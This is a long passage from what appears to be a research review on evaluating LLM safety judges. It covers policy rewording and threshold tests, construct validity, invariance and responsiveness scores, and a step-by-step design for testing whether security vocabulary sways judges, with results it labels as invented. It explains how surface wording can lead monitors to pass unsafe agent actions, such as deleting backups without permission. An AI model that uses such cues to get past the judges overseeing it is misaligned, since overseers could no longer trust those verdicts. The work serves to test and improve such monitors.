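*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* turns this distinction into three principles for judges of agents:

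- A verdict should stay the same when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning.
- When the policy becomes stricter or more lenient, verdicts should move in the matching direction.
- Any remaining instability should fall mainly on cases about which people disagree.

A test of paraphrases alone would be misleading, because a judge that ignored its policy completely would pass it.

The study's basic policy lists six kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as sharing a user's data without authorisation. A language model rewrote the policy in three ways meant to preserve its meaning. The first changes the grammar, for instance from active to passive. The second uses synonyms, so that "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization" becomes a rule that the agent "is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent". The third moves the exception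 to the front, so that the same clause first says when sharing is acceptable and then calls all other sharing a violation.

Three annotators compared the rewrites with the originals on six points: how strongly the policy forbids something, which behaviour it covers, what exceptions it allows, who has to justify an action, which verdict applies in cases of doubt, and how serious a risk has to be. A rewrite passed only if all three found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the team regenerated the rest until they passed.

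The annotators may have accepted some loose synonyms. For example, "consent" is not quite "authorization", since an employer can authorise a disclosure that the person concerned never consented to. But the synonym rewrites changed the fewest verdicts for every judge, so loose synonyms cannot explain the main results.

The table gives each judge's excess flip rate, which is its flip rate after a rewrite minus its noise floor, in percentage points. A negative number means the rewrite flipped fewer verdicts than running the same prompt again. The last column gives the share of verdicts that flipped when a lenient policy replaced a strict one.

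| Judge | Grammar | Synonyms | Exception moved | Noise floor | Strict to lenient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 6.8% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 0.7% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 5.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 1.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 6.3% | 59.0% |

Moving an exception had the largest effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The verdicts of GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier-scale judge in the test, changed no more under the rewrites than they did from noise alone. The highest figure, 10.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash, is the least reliable. It fell to 2.1 when the team collected the data again, possibly because the provider had since updated the model. DeepSeek-V3.2's figure was similar both times, at 9.1 points and then 9.5.

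For the third principle, the study used records that people had labelled twice, once under strict rules and once under lenient ones. It calls a record clear if the two labels agree. When a rewrite kept the policy's meaning, the share of flips that were on clear records ranged from 18% to 43% across judges. This share is harder to interpret than the excess flip rate because it does not subtract noise. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's share was 31%, although rewrites flipped no more of its verdicts than repetition did.

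The team also added irrelevant notes to the policy, such as a version number and a review date. These notes flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts for the four smaller judges, again without correcting for noise. Of the 43 flips, 35 went from safe to unsafe, so official-sounding text in an instruction may make a judge stricter. Similar text in an agent's record could have a different effect, because it would describe the agent rather than the standard the agent has to meet.

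### From a strict policy to a lenient one

The strict and lenient policies covered the same six kinds of behaviour. The strict policy used phrases such as "must not" and "no exceptions", and instructed the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient policy used phrases such as "should avoid", and instructed the judge to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one flipped 516 verdicts across the five judges, all but one from unsafe to safe, so the policy clearly affected their verdicts.

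In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, switching the policy flipped at least three times as many verdicts as any paraphrase did, so the paper's conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength" is too strong as a general claim. It is more convincing for small changes. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" changed DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts no more than noise did, whereas moving an exception, which should have had no effect, produced a change 9.1 points above noise. However, such a slight softening should probably leave most verdicts unchanged anyway.

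A judge can also flip too often, even in the right direction. People gave the clear records the same label under strict and lenient rules, so a judge arguably should have too, but the four smaller judges flipped on 30% to 68% of them. The comparison is inexact because people and judges worked from different policies, but these judges seem to have changed their verdicts much more than people did. This may be because both of the judges' policies named a verdict for doubtful cases, and a judge can apply such a default widely without looking more closely at what the agent did.

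### Resistance to a new definition

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tested the effect of changing the list of dangers rather than the threshold. Its 13 judges included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three moderation models. The judges mostly assessed users' requests, using a definition that covered five topics: misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. For most topics, neutral information counted as low severity and therefore as safe.

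The team then altered the definition in two ways. Under one version, everything about self-harm was safe and everything about sex was unsafe. Under the other, any mention of the five topics was unsafe, even in a neutral question such as "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" The new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but the judges changed only 5% on average.

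Removing the definition made almost no difference to accuracy, so the original definition was evidently close to the standard the judges apply by default. A judge can therefore agree well with human labels made under a policy without following that policy, as long as its default standard of safety is similar.

When the team declared that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges correctly classified more than 95% of a set of texts about sports and other harmless topics, so the judges' resistance was not a general failure to follow instructions. The team then applied the same rule to the multilingual requests. None mentioned sport, so all of them should have counted as safe. Most judges still complied, but the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya got between 15% and 45% wrong.

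Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed under the two altered definitions. The team concludes that the judges understood the definitions but that the concept of safety kept them judging as they had been trained to. The result fits that explanation, but the relabelled prompt also had a simpler structure, which may account for some of the improvement. It assigned each kind of content directly to a category, whereas the original prompt first assigned a severity level and then derived the verdict from it.

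More flips also did not always mean better verdicts. The numbered labels gave higher balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's accuracy on safe items and on unsafe ones) than the other set in eight of ten comparisons across different datasets and definitions. In one of the other two, balanced accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing.

A related experiment gave the judges facts instead of definitions. The team collected 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, which would have been absent from many of the judges' training data. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and its maximum is 1.) Explanations did not consistently help on the multilingual requests, where most of the terms were probably already in the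 training data. Judges were also more likely to change their verdicts when a request contained rare words.

Judges therefore seem to use information that fills a gap but seldom revise an association they already have. "Encrypted" and "authenticated" are common words with established associations, so a note in the prompt explaining that encryption does not make a deletion harmless might have less effect than one explaining new slang. Nobody appears to have tested this.

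### Following a threshold while resisting a definition

Judges flipped up to 70.5% of their verdicts in response to a lenient policy, but made only about a third of the changes that a new definition required. A plausible explanation is that a judge ranks cases from harmless to dangerous according to what it learned in training, and that the instruction mainly sets the cut-off. The judge could then follow "Lean towards safe" by moving the cut-off, but would have to re-rank the cases to follow "Self-harm is safe and sex is unsafe".

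The definition that made every mention of the five topics unsafe fits this account less well, since it also sets a stricter threshold and the judges resisted it too. But it sets the threshold so low that even a request for help counts as unsafe, whereas the strict policy for agents mostly changed how judges should resolve doubts. The two studies also used different judges and different kinds of text. Testing the explanation properly would require trying both kinds of instruction change with the same judges on the same items.

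Zhang found that rewording a prompt caused large swings in judges' harmful-response rates, while *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* reports that three rewordings of its prompt left most judges' accuracy about the same. These findings can both be true, because a judge that becomes stricter catches more harmful items but also wrongly flags more harmless ones, so its accuracy may not change even when its harmful-response rate does. The second study's five topics also did not include copyright, which caused most of the variation Zhang found.

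### What a short criterion leaves open

The criterion "Prefer the safer behaviour" doesn't define safety, so the judge has to supply its own definition. If that definition matches the tester's, stating one in the criterion may not improve the verdicts, as the experiment without a stated definition suggests. But the tester can't tell from the criterion which definition the judge will use, and different judges may use different ones.

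In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) measured how far judges agree on what counts as safe. Six judges answered yes-or-no questions about replies from GPT-4o-mini, including whether each reply was safe, whether it refused and whether it gave warnings. Some replies dealt with obvious harms such as violence, while others gave advice or made decisions in areas such as finance and hiring.

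The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance. For the English replies about obvious harms, alpha was 0.90 on whether the reply refused and 0.60 on whether it was safe. For the English replies giving advice, alpha on safety was −0.04. Pairs of judges still gave the same answer 74% of the time, but only because most judges called nearly everything safe.

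Much of this disagreement probably came from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. Six judges form 15 pairs, and each judge belongs to five of them, so a single dissenter could account for nearly all of the disagreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 applied a stricter idea of safety than the others, and without a definition of safety there is no way to say which idea was correct.

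The judges agreed little on whether advice gave enough warnings (0.13). They agreed more on whether it explained its reasoning (0.54), which is easier to see in the text. Even a single judge could be inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the Hindi translation of one reply unsafe because it lacked warnings, but called the English original safe although it lacked them too.

A short criterion also does not specify how to weigh one danger against another. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of gap in general evaluation in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, using pairs of answers that were each better on different criteria. When the instructions did not specify how to weigh the criteria, GPT-6.1 Sol failed to state the extra assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 cases. Someone reading only those verdicts would not know that the judge had added its own priority.

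Pan and colleagues gave six smaller open-weight models the exact results on each criterion and told them to declare the comparison undecided when the criteria conflicted. The models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of these conflicts. Models with step-by-step reasoning switched on almost never did so in a similar test. Better reasoning can therefore help a judge follow a rule, but it can't tell the judge which criterion should take priority if the tester hasn't specified one.

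Longer instructions don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), a study of general evaluation, models that each wrote their own detailed rubric barely agreed with one another, with average correlations of 0.22 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.25 for Qwen3-235B. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric made judges agree more with each other but not with people. Extra detail helps only if it captures what the tester means and the judge follows it. The content-only rubric shows that this is possible, since it cut GPT-4o-mini's errors on harmful replies to which a refusal had been added.

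The word "prefer" also poses a problem because it implies comparing two items. The safety experiments described here asked for a verdict on one item at a time, where an instruction to be strict or lenient can move the cut-off. A pairwise comparison has no cut-off, except perhaps for declaring a tie. Its result depends on which behaviour the judge ranks as more dangerous, and that ranking seems to be what instructions change least.

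## Measuring whether a judge is both stable and responsive

Most of the experiments described so far change the wording of a text and check whether the verdict stays the same. A judge that called everything unsafe would never change its verdict, so it would pass most of these tests. To find out whether a judge assesses behaviour, a tester also has to change the behaviour and check that the verdict changes with it.

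### Reliable but not valid

Social scientists use the term "construct" for something they want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or how democratic a country is. A measurement has construct validity if it reflects the construct itself and not just something that tends to accompany it. For a safety judge, the construct is whether the behaviour is safe.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, apply this framework to LLM judges and distinguish validity from reliability. Random error makes a measurement unreliable, so repeating it gives different results, while systematic error makes it invalid in a way that repetition does not reveal. Kitchen scales that always show 50 grams too much are reliable but not valid.

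Judges can have the same fault. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 16 judges several times on identical comparisons. Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts most consistently, with a test-retest score of 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges in the study, so its verdicts depended partly on the order of the answers.

Two components of construct validity matter most here. Convergent validity means that the results agree with an accepted measure of the same thing, such as human ratings. Discriminant validity means that the results do not also reflect some other property. Developers mostly check convergent validity, but a judge that scores responses higher because they apologise lacks discriminant validity.

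### Edits that should change the answer, and edits that should not

The idea of testing a language model with both kinds of edit comes from software engineering. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which tests language models without looking inside them. In an invariance test, the tester changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer, while in a directional expectation test the change should move the answer in a known direction. Neither test needs labelled data, because the tester only compares the model's answers before and after the change.

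Ribeiro and colleagues used both kinds of test on programs that rate the sentiment of tweets about airlines. Changing a place name, for instance from Cuba to Canada, should not affect the rating, but it changed the prediction of Google's commercial model in 20.8% of cases. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make the rating more positive, but it did in 34.6% of cases with the same model.

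A model that gave every tweet the same rating would pass this directional test, because its rating would never become more positive. Other directional tests are stricter and require a particular new answer. For example, if two duplicate questions ask about the population of England and the tester changes one to ask about Turkey, the model must now answer that they are not duplicates.

Contrast sets focus on edits of this stricter kind. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts on ten datasets to make small edits to test items, usually ones that change the correct label. In one dataset, a true caption describes two similar dogs face to face, and replacing "dogs" with "cats" makes it false. The rest of the item stays almost the same, so a model that relied on those other features gets the wrong answer. Performance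 fell by up to 25% on the edited items. The experts wrote their edits without consulting a model's answers so that the test would not focus on that model's particular weaknesses.

### Defining S and R

Chen and colleagues apply the same pair of requirements to judges. An edit T turns an item x into a new item Tx, and J(x) is the judge's verdict on x under a fixed criterion. They define

S = P[J(x) = J(Tx)], for edits that leave the intended property unchanged

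R = P[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)], for edits that change the intended property

S is the judge's invariance and R is its responsiveness. Both depend on which items and edits the tester chose, so neither is a fixed characteristic of a judge.

A judge that always gives the same verdict scores (1, 0), and one that changes its verdict after any edit scores (0, 1). Each gets a perfect score on one measure without assessing the intended property.

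Some real judges come close to these extremes. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, gave Llama 3 70B a correct reference answer and asked it to grade edited copies. The model withheld full marks from at least 95% of the copies that contained errors, but also from 87% of the copies with harmless edits.

Averaging S and R does not solve the problem. Both extreme judges average 0.5, as does a judge that chooses between two verdicts by tossing a coin. Scores of (0.95, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.95) both average 0.625, although the first judge misses most real changes and the second reacts to most harmless ones. A judge can only average 0.95 if both its scores are at least 0.9, so Chen and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that no single number can separate a valid judge from a broken one. But for the middling scores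 that judges tend to get, an average hides which fault a judge has.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, defend single numbers. They argue that two figures make it hard to choose between judges when each judge is better on one of them. For judges that label items one at a time, they recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of safe items labelled safe. It ranks judges in the same order as Youden's J, which is the sum of those two shares minus 1. The figure corresponding to Youden's J here would be

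S + R − 1 = R − (1 − S)

This score is the rate at which a judge changes its verdict when it should, minus the rate at which it changes its verdict when it should not. A judge that always changes its verdict, one that never does, and one that decides by coin toss all score 0. The score is a useful summary, but it gives missed changes and unwarranted changes equal weight, which a safety tester may not want.

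Even a score of (1, 1) does not prove that a judge is valid. A judge that called every safe act unsafe and every unsafe act safe would also score (1, 1), because S and R count changes in the verdict, not correct verdicts. The tester therefore needs to compare at least some verdicts with the right answers.

### Why responsiveness needs a fixed level of stability

Doddapaneni and colleagues measured both the stability and the responsiveness of judges two years before Chen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured responsiveness. The earlier study used 2,400 edited copies of answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. Of these, 516 had changes that should not affect the score, such as a paraphrase, and the rest had deliberate errors. GPT-4 Turbo then graded the originals and the copies with several prompts. In the table, S is the share of harmless edits that left the score unchanged,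 and the other columns give the share of errors that changed it.

| Prompt for GPT-4 Turbo | S | R, writing errors | R, factual errors | R, errors in following instructions | R, reasoning errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score only | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Explanation and score | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Explanation and score, with one criterion and a rubric | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

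With the prompt that asks for an explanation without a rubric, the judge changed its score after 46% of factual errors, the highest rate of any prompt, but also after 29% of harmless edits. The difference is 17 percentage points, compared with 21 for the rubric prompt. Much of the apparent advantage came from the judge changing its score more readily after any kind of edit.

The scale may explain part of this. The rubric prompt used scores from 1 to 3, so a small error might not have lowered the score by a whole point. When Doddapaneni and colleagues extended the scale to 5, the judge detected slightly more errors.

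Comparing two judges' responsiveness is therefore fair only if the judges are about equally stable. To achieve this, Chen and colleagues ask each judge for a graded score and convert the scores into verdicts using an adjustable cut-off. Each cut-off gives a different combination of S and R, and these combinations form a curve. The method works even for commercial models whose internals are hidden, because it needs only the score the judge returns. Chen and colleagues then compare all the judges at cut-offs where S is at least 0.90.

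### Seven judges and exaggerated scientific claims

Chen and colleagues used overclaiming as the construct in their experiment. A scientific statement overclaims when it goes further than its evidence. They chose this construct because changing a few words can turn a justified claim into an exaggerated one. Some edits widened a claim's scope (the range of cases it covers), and others increased its strength (how definite it is about those cases). For example, if the evidence supports "the drug may reduce pain in older patients", then "the drug may reduce pain in all patients" has too wide a scope, and "the drug reduces pain in older patients" is too strong.

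One language model wrote the edits. A second, from a different family, checked that the facts were the same and that only the intended feature had changed. Three annotators then read each pair of sentences alongside the evidence, without knowing which sentence was edited, and said which, if either, claimed too much. Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if most of the annotators saw the intended effect, and excluded any type of edit on which pairs of annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. The LLM judges came from other model families.

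The human step was necessary. In an earlier version, the checking model could reject edits that it classified as not widening the claim. It rejected all 12 strength edits in one batch, and each time its output noted the change but called it immaterial. This filter would have kept only the edits that a language model could already detect, making the judges look more responsive than they are.

Of the 288 edits meant to exaggerate a claim, 246 were kept, as were 96 of the 190 meant to leave it unchanged. The table below gives the results for the seven judges. Its last column shows how often a judge gave the same sentence the same score twice at temperature 0.

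| Judge | S | R | R, scope edits | R, strength edits | Same score on repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 0.41 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 0.68 |
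| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.97 |
| *Mean* | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 | |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the exaggerations. Even the most responsive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, kept its verdict after more than two in five exaggerations. Llama 4 Scout behaved much like a judge that never changes its verdict, yet a test of stability alone would have ranked it joint first.

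Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely repeated its exact score, but noise can explain only a small part of its 56.1% responsiveness. Noise should affect verdicts about equally for harmless edits and for the edits that test responsiveness, and harmless edits changed its verdict only 8.3% of the time.

The judges are only roughly matched on S, which ranges from 0.906 to 0.979. GLM-4.7 Flash's scores clustered on so few values that only two cut-offs were usable, so Chen and colleagues could not compare it at a lower S, where it might have been more responsive. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and the strongest models of 2026 might do better.

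The judges detected scope edits more often than strength edits, by 12.1 percentage points on average (interval 5.2 to 18.9). Every judge showed a difference in this direction, although Llama 4 Scout's was only 0.3 points. Chen and colleagues had predicted 33 points and had said in advance that anything below 10 would count as a refutation, so the result passed only narrowly.

Detection rates differ more between individual types of edit than between the two groups. Judges detected 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier (such as "some" to "all"), but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". Removing a condition counts as a strength edit, yet judges detected it more often (37.9%) than two of the four types of scope edit. Chen and colleagues suggest that judges miss removed hedges because the remaining sentence is fluent and contains no sign that anything is missing.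 If so, a judge of agents might also miss the removal of a phrase such as "after asking the owner".

Two claims in the paper go beyond its experiments. The abstract says that asking a model to be accurate has opposite effects on scope and strength, but the results section lists this as not measured. The conclusion also refers to a test, which Chen and colleagues had not yet run, of whether combining several runs or several judges improves stability without improving responsiveness. Their mathematics shows that S can rise without R rising, but not that it usually does.

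### When people disagree about a harmless edit

Chen and colleagues planned five types of harmless edit but dropped two because the annotators could not agree that they were harmless. One type lengthened a sentence without adding information, and pairs of annotators agreed on 68.9% of these edits. The other restated something already in the sentence in more detail, and pairs agreed on only 40.4%.

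Part of the problem was that the model writing the edits padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which sound empty but make a claim that the evidence may not support. For 67.4% of the first 46 edits, a majority of annotators thought the edit had changed how far the claim went. After the team added a program to block such phrases, that share fell to 10.9%.

The annotators still disagreed. One thought that 32 of the 46 new edits changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. They disagreed about additions such as changing "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". The instructions did not specify whether describing a thing more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it.

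Changing "the database" to "the encrypted database" is this kind of edit, so annotators could disagree about security vocabulary in the same way.

The three remaining types of edit changed a sentence's formatting, register or clause order, and flipped 2.9%, 5.3% and 8.4% of verdicts respectively. The average S of 0.945 therefore covers only edits that everyone agreed were harmless, and might have been lower with a wider selection.

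None of these figures transfers directly to safety. Whether a claim is exaggerated can depend on a single "may", while an agent deleting backups without permission is much more conspicuous, so judges may well notice changes of that kind more often. The same method can be used for safety, provided that people decide which edits make behaviour safer or less safe.

### Why agreement with labels is not enough

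The apology experiment showed that a judge can agree with people relatively well and still strongly prefer apologies. Chen and colleagues' audit of public datasets helps explain how. They trained three simple classifiers to predict the datasets' labels. One used only the length of a text, another used ten counts of features such as digits, punctuation and hedging words, and the third used short sequences of characters.

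For pairs of answers, where guessing is right half the time, the classifiers reproduced 62.4% of the labels in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, 54.7% in RM-Bench and, as already mentioned, 67.4% in MT-Bench. The fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers, so it has no comparable figure. The classifier that used characters could detect some content, because sequences of three to five letters can identify a word like "sorry". For a safety dataset this would be an advantage, since "sorry" is the kind of cue that an audit should detect.

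RM-Bench probably did best because its designers wrote each answer in three styles and compared them in every combination, which makes style a poor guide to the label. At the other extreme, the classifiers reproduced 99.6% of the labels in a dataset that some of the same researchers had built. Its labels depended only on which of two procedures had produced the text, and each procedure left its own traces in the style. A safety dataset could have the same flaw if one prompt generated all the safe examples and another generated all the unsafe ones.

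A judge can reach high agreement on such data and still be wrong whenever wording and behaviour conflict. Suppose that in 90% of items the wording matches the behaviour, so that safe acts come with safety wording and unsafe acts come without it. A judge gets 95% of these items right, but only 30% of the remaining 10%, where the wording is misleading. Its overall agreement with correct labels is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885

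The judge reaches 88.5% agreement overall but is wrong on 70% of the items that test whether it follows the behaviour or the wording. A judge that used only the wording would do slightly better, at 90%. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers publish the best surface classifier's result next to the judge's own.

Agreement can also mislead when unsafe behaviour is rare. Collot and colleagues describe two judges tested on 1,000 items, of which 83 broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and was right on 85% of all items. The other caught 57% but was right on 90% of all items, because it raised fewer false alarms. A judge that labelled everything safe would have been more accurate than either, at 91.7%. The first judge scores higher on Youden's J, at 0.61 against 0.49.

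Researchers disagree about the best remedy. Norman and colleagues recommend Cohen's kappa as the main figure because raw agreement includes matches that occur by chance. On MT-Bench, their judges' raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. Chance alone can't explain this gap. If three verdicts were equally likely, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report roughly 0.48. Part of the difference probably arises because their agreement figure excludes items that people labelled as ties. Collot and colleagues object to kappa because it also depends on how common violations are, and because it measures consistency between two raters when the aim is to find the correct answer. Neither kappa nor balanced accuracy accounts for surface cues, because both compare the same verdicts with the same labels.

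Chehbouni and colleagues question the human labels used to validate judges. People who collect ratings often define their criteria vaguely or not at all, and those who later test judges may use different definitions. In the SummEval dataset, for instance, people rated the fluency of summaries from 1 to 5. Of three later papers that used the dataset to validate judges, one gave the judge no definition of fluency and another used a new one. Some also used different scales. High agreement between people and a judge is hard to interpret when their definitions or scales differ.

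Newer proposals for validating judges still do little to test responsiveness. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) evaluates eight judges on four properties: validity (measured as accuracy and correlation with labels), robustness to bias, whether different judges make independent errors, and whether others can check how a verdict came about. Norman and colleagues' five-step protocol requires correcting for chance, swapping positions, repeating runs, using at least two benchmarks, and checking that a very consistent judge is not also biased. Neither includes an edit that changes only the property the judge is meant to assess.

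Agreement is more informative when the items make shortcuts difficult. The kappa of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, but only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, where they record people's preferences. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so a developer who had consulted only MT-Bench would have badly overestimated its ability to recognise a correct answer.

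Pairs that differ only in the intended property are a stronger test, because a judge can choose correctly only by noticing that difference. Its agreement with the labels on these pairs therefore measures responsiveness. However, as Gardner and colleagues say of contrast sets, such a test can reveal faults but cannot prove that there are none. For example, a judge whose verdicts don't change when the word "encrypted" is added might still be misled by "sandboxed".

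## A crossed test for security vocabulary, step by step

A crossed test describes both safe and unsafe behaviour with and without the surface cue, so a tester can compare the effect of the words with the effect of the behaviour. The procedure below shows how to run one for security vocabulary, using invented results from 200 scenarios and a judge that labels one record at a time "safe" or "unsafe".

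### Writing the scenarios

Each scenario needs a request, a safe action and an unsafe action. In the earlier example, the agent either asks the owner which files to remove or deletes the backups without asking.

The record has to state the action in full, so that the judge does not need to use the wording as evidence. For a real agent, the record should include the log of commands as well as the final message. Google learned this while testing a plug-in for coding agents, according to ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める*, a Japanese news report from October 2026. Google's judge at first read only the agents' final answers, and in a test with 11 prompts it marked as failures three runs that had met the standard. An agent may check a command before running it and not mention the check in its answer.

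The unsafe actions should vary in severity. A judge will probably rate a blatant act unsafe whatever the wording, and it may rate a very subtle one safe even when the wording is plain, so security vocabulary can do little to change the verdict in either case. The Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* likewise recommends testing judges on both obvious and subtle failures.

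Subtle cases should still have a right answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that raters often find more than one rating reasonable, but many rating tasks force them to choose one. A tester can instead let annotators mark both "safe" and "unsafe" as reasonable and drop any scenario where they do.

### The four versions and the control wordings

The tester writes each action once in plain words and once in security vocabulary, which gives four versions per scenario and 800 records in total. Only the opening phrase should differ between the two wordings, and a simple program can check this.

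A difference in results between these two wordings could still come from something other than security vocabulary, such as length or a technical tone. Control wordings help to separate these causes. Each phrase below can precede either "the agent deleted the backups without asking the owner" or its safe counterpart.

| Wording | Opening phrase | What a change in the verdict would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
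| Plain words | In the afternoon session on the company database | (baseline) |
| Security vocabulary | In the authenticated session on the encrypted database | The effect under test |
| Technical terms from another field | In the asynchronous session on the relational database | The judge favours technical or longer text |
| Security words in names | In the Authentication Team session on the Encryption Team database | The judge responds to the words even when they claim no protection |
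| Alarming words | In the attack-response session on the malware-sample database | The judge treats alarming words as signs of danger |

"Asynchronous" and "relational" have 22 letters in total, as do "authenticated" and "encrypted". Matching length matters because judges respond to it differently. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik reports that Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was almost neutral.

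The team names need their own baseline, such as "In the Administration Team session on the Purchasing Team database", which has the same length. A team name might still suggest expertise, and in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment a favourable reputation made several models less likely to report a flaw. Meeting-room names would avoid this problem.

The alarming words matter most when the behaviour is safe, because they could lead the judge to flag it wrongly. If "malware" lowers the share of safe acts judged safe, the judge may also wrongly flag agents that report honestly on security work.

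The request should already contain the facts behind each wording, or the wording would give the judge new information. One request could cover the plain, security and technical wordings. The alarming words need separate requests and their own plain versions, because otherwise "malware" would appear in every prompt.

### Asking people whether the behaviour stayed the same

The tester may think that "encrypted" adds nothing to a record, but other people should confirm it. This takes two checks.

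In one check, annotators read single records and label the behaviour safe or unsafe. No annotator should see both wordings of the same action, because security vocabulary may sway people as well as LLM judges. If annotators who read the security version call more unsafe acts safe than those who read the other version, this suggests that the wording affects people too, which a comparison of judges alone would not show.

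In the other check, different annotators see both wordings side by side, without knowing which came first or what the test is about. They judge whether the agent did anything different and whether a protection appears in only one record. The tester drops any scenario where a majority answers yes to either question, and should set a minimum level of agreement in advance, as Chen and colleagues did.

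Some scenarios will fail, so the tester should write more than 200. In Chen and colleagues' study, automatic checks discarded 24.2% of all candidate edits before any annotator saw them, and the annotators' labels then ruled out about half of the edits meant to be harmless. With the same losses, a tester would need about 520 harmless edits to keep 200. Short edits to a fixed phrase should fail less often, because the annotation losses came almost entirely from longer additions.

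Three annotators per record are probably enough if the scenarios are clear. A majority vote sets the label here, and for that case a study described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* found it better to spend the budget on many items with a few raters each. Capturing the full range of opinion generally took more than ten raters per item. Two annotators would be too few, because they can reveal a disagreement but not settle it, as Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* notes.

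### Running the judge

The tester shuffles all 800 records into one random order and sends each to the judge in a new conversation, so that no verdict can influence the next. If all the plain versions ran on Monday and all the security versions on Tuesday, a difference between the two days could look like an effect of vocabulary. According to Scale AI's post *smoothing out llm variance*, results from the same test can differ by 10% to 15% from one day to the next.

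Each record should also go through the judge at least twice more, unchanged, to measure the noise floor. *Rating Roulette* (2025) observes that existing benchmarks don't record whether a human annotator would give the same answer again. Asking the annotators to relabel a few dozen records would fill that gap with little extra work.

For a pairwise judge, showing all six pairs in both orders takes 12 comparisons per scenario, or 2,400 in total, before any repeats. This need not be expensive. Zhou and colleagues spent less than $10 running eight judges on 600 replies, each in several versions.

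### Reading the four shares

Suppose that the judge calls the following shares of the records safe.

| Behaviour | Plain words | Security vocabulary | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe (200 scenarios) | 0.90 | 0.94 | +0.04 |
| Unsafe (200 scenarios) | 0.20 | 0.45 | +0.25 |

The behaviour effect is the average share for safe behaviour minus the average share for unsafe behaviour:

(0.90 + 0.94) / 2 − (0.20 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.92 − 0.325 = 0.595

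The vocabulary effect is the average share for security vocabulary minus the average share for plain words:

(0.94 + 0.45) / 2 − (0.90 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.695 − 0.55 = 0.145

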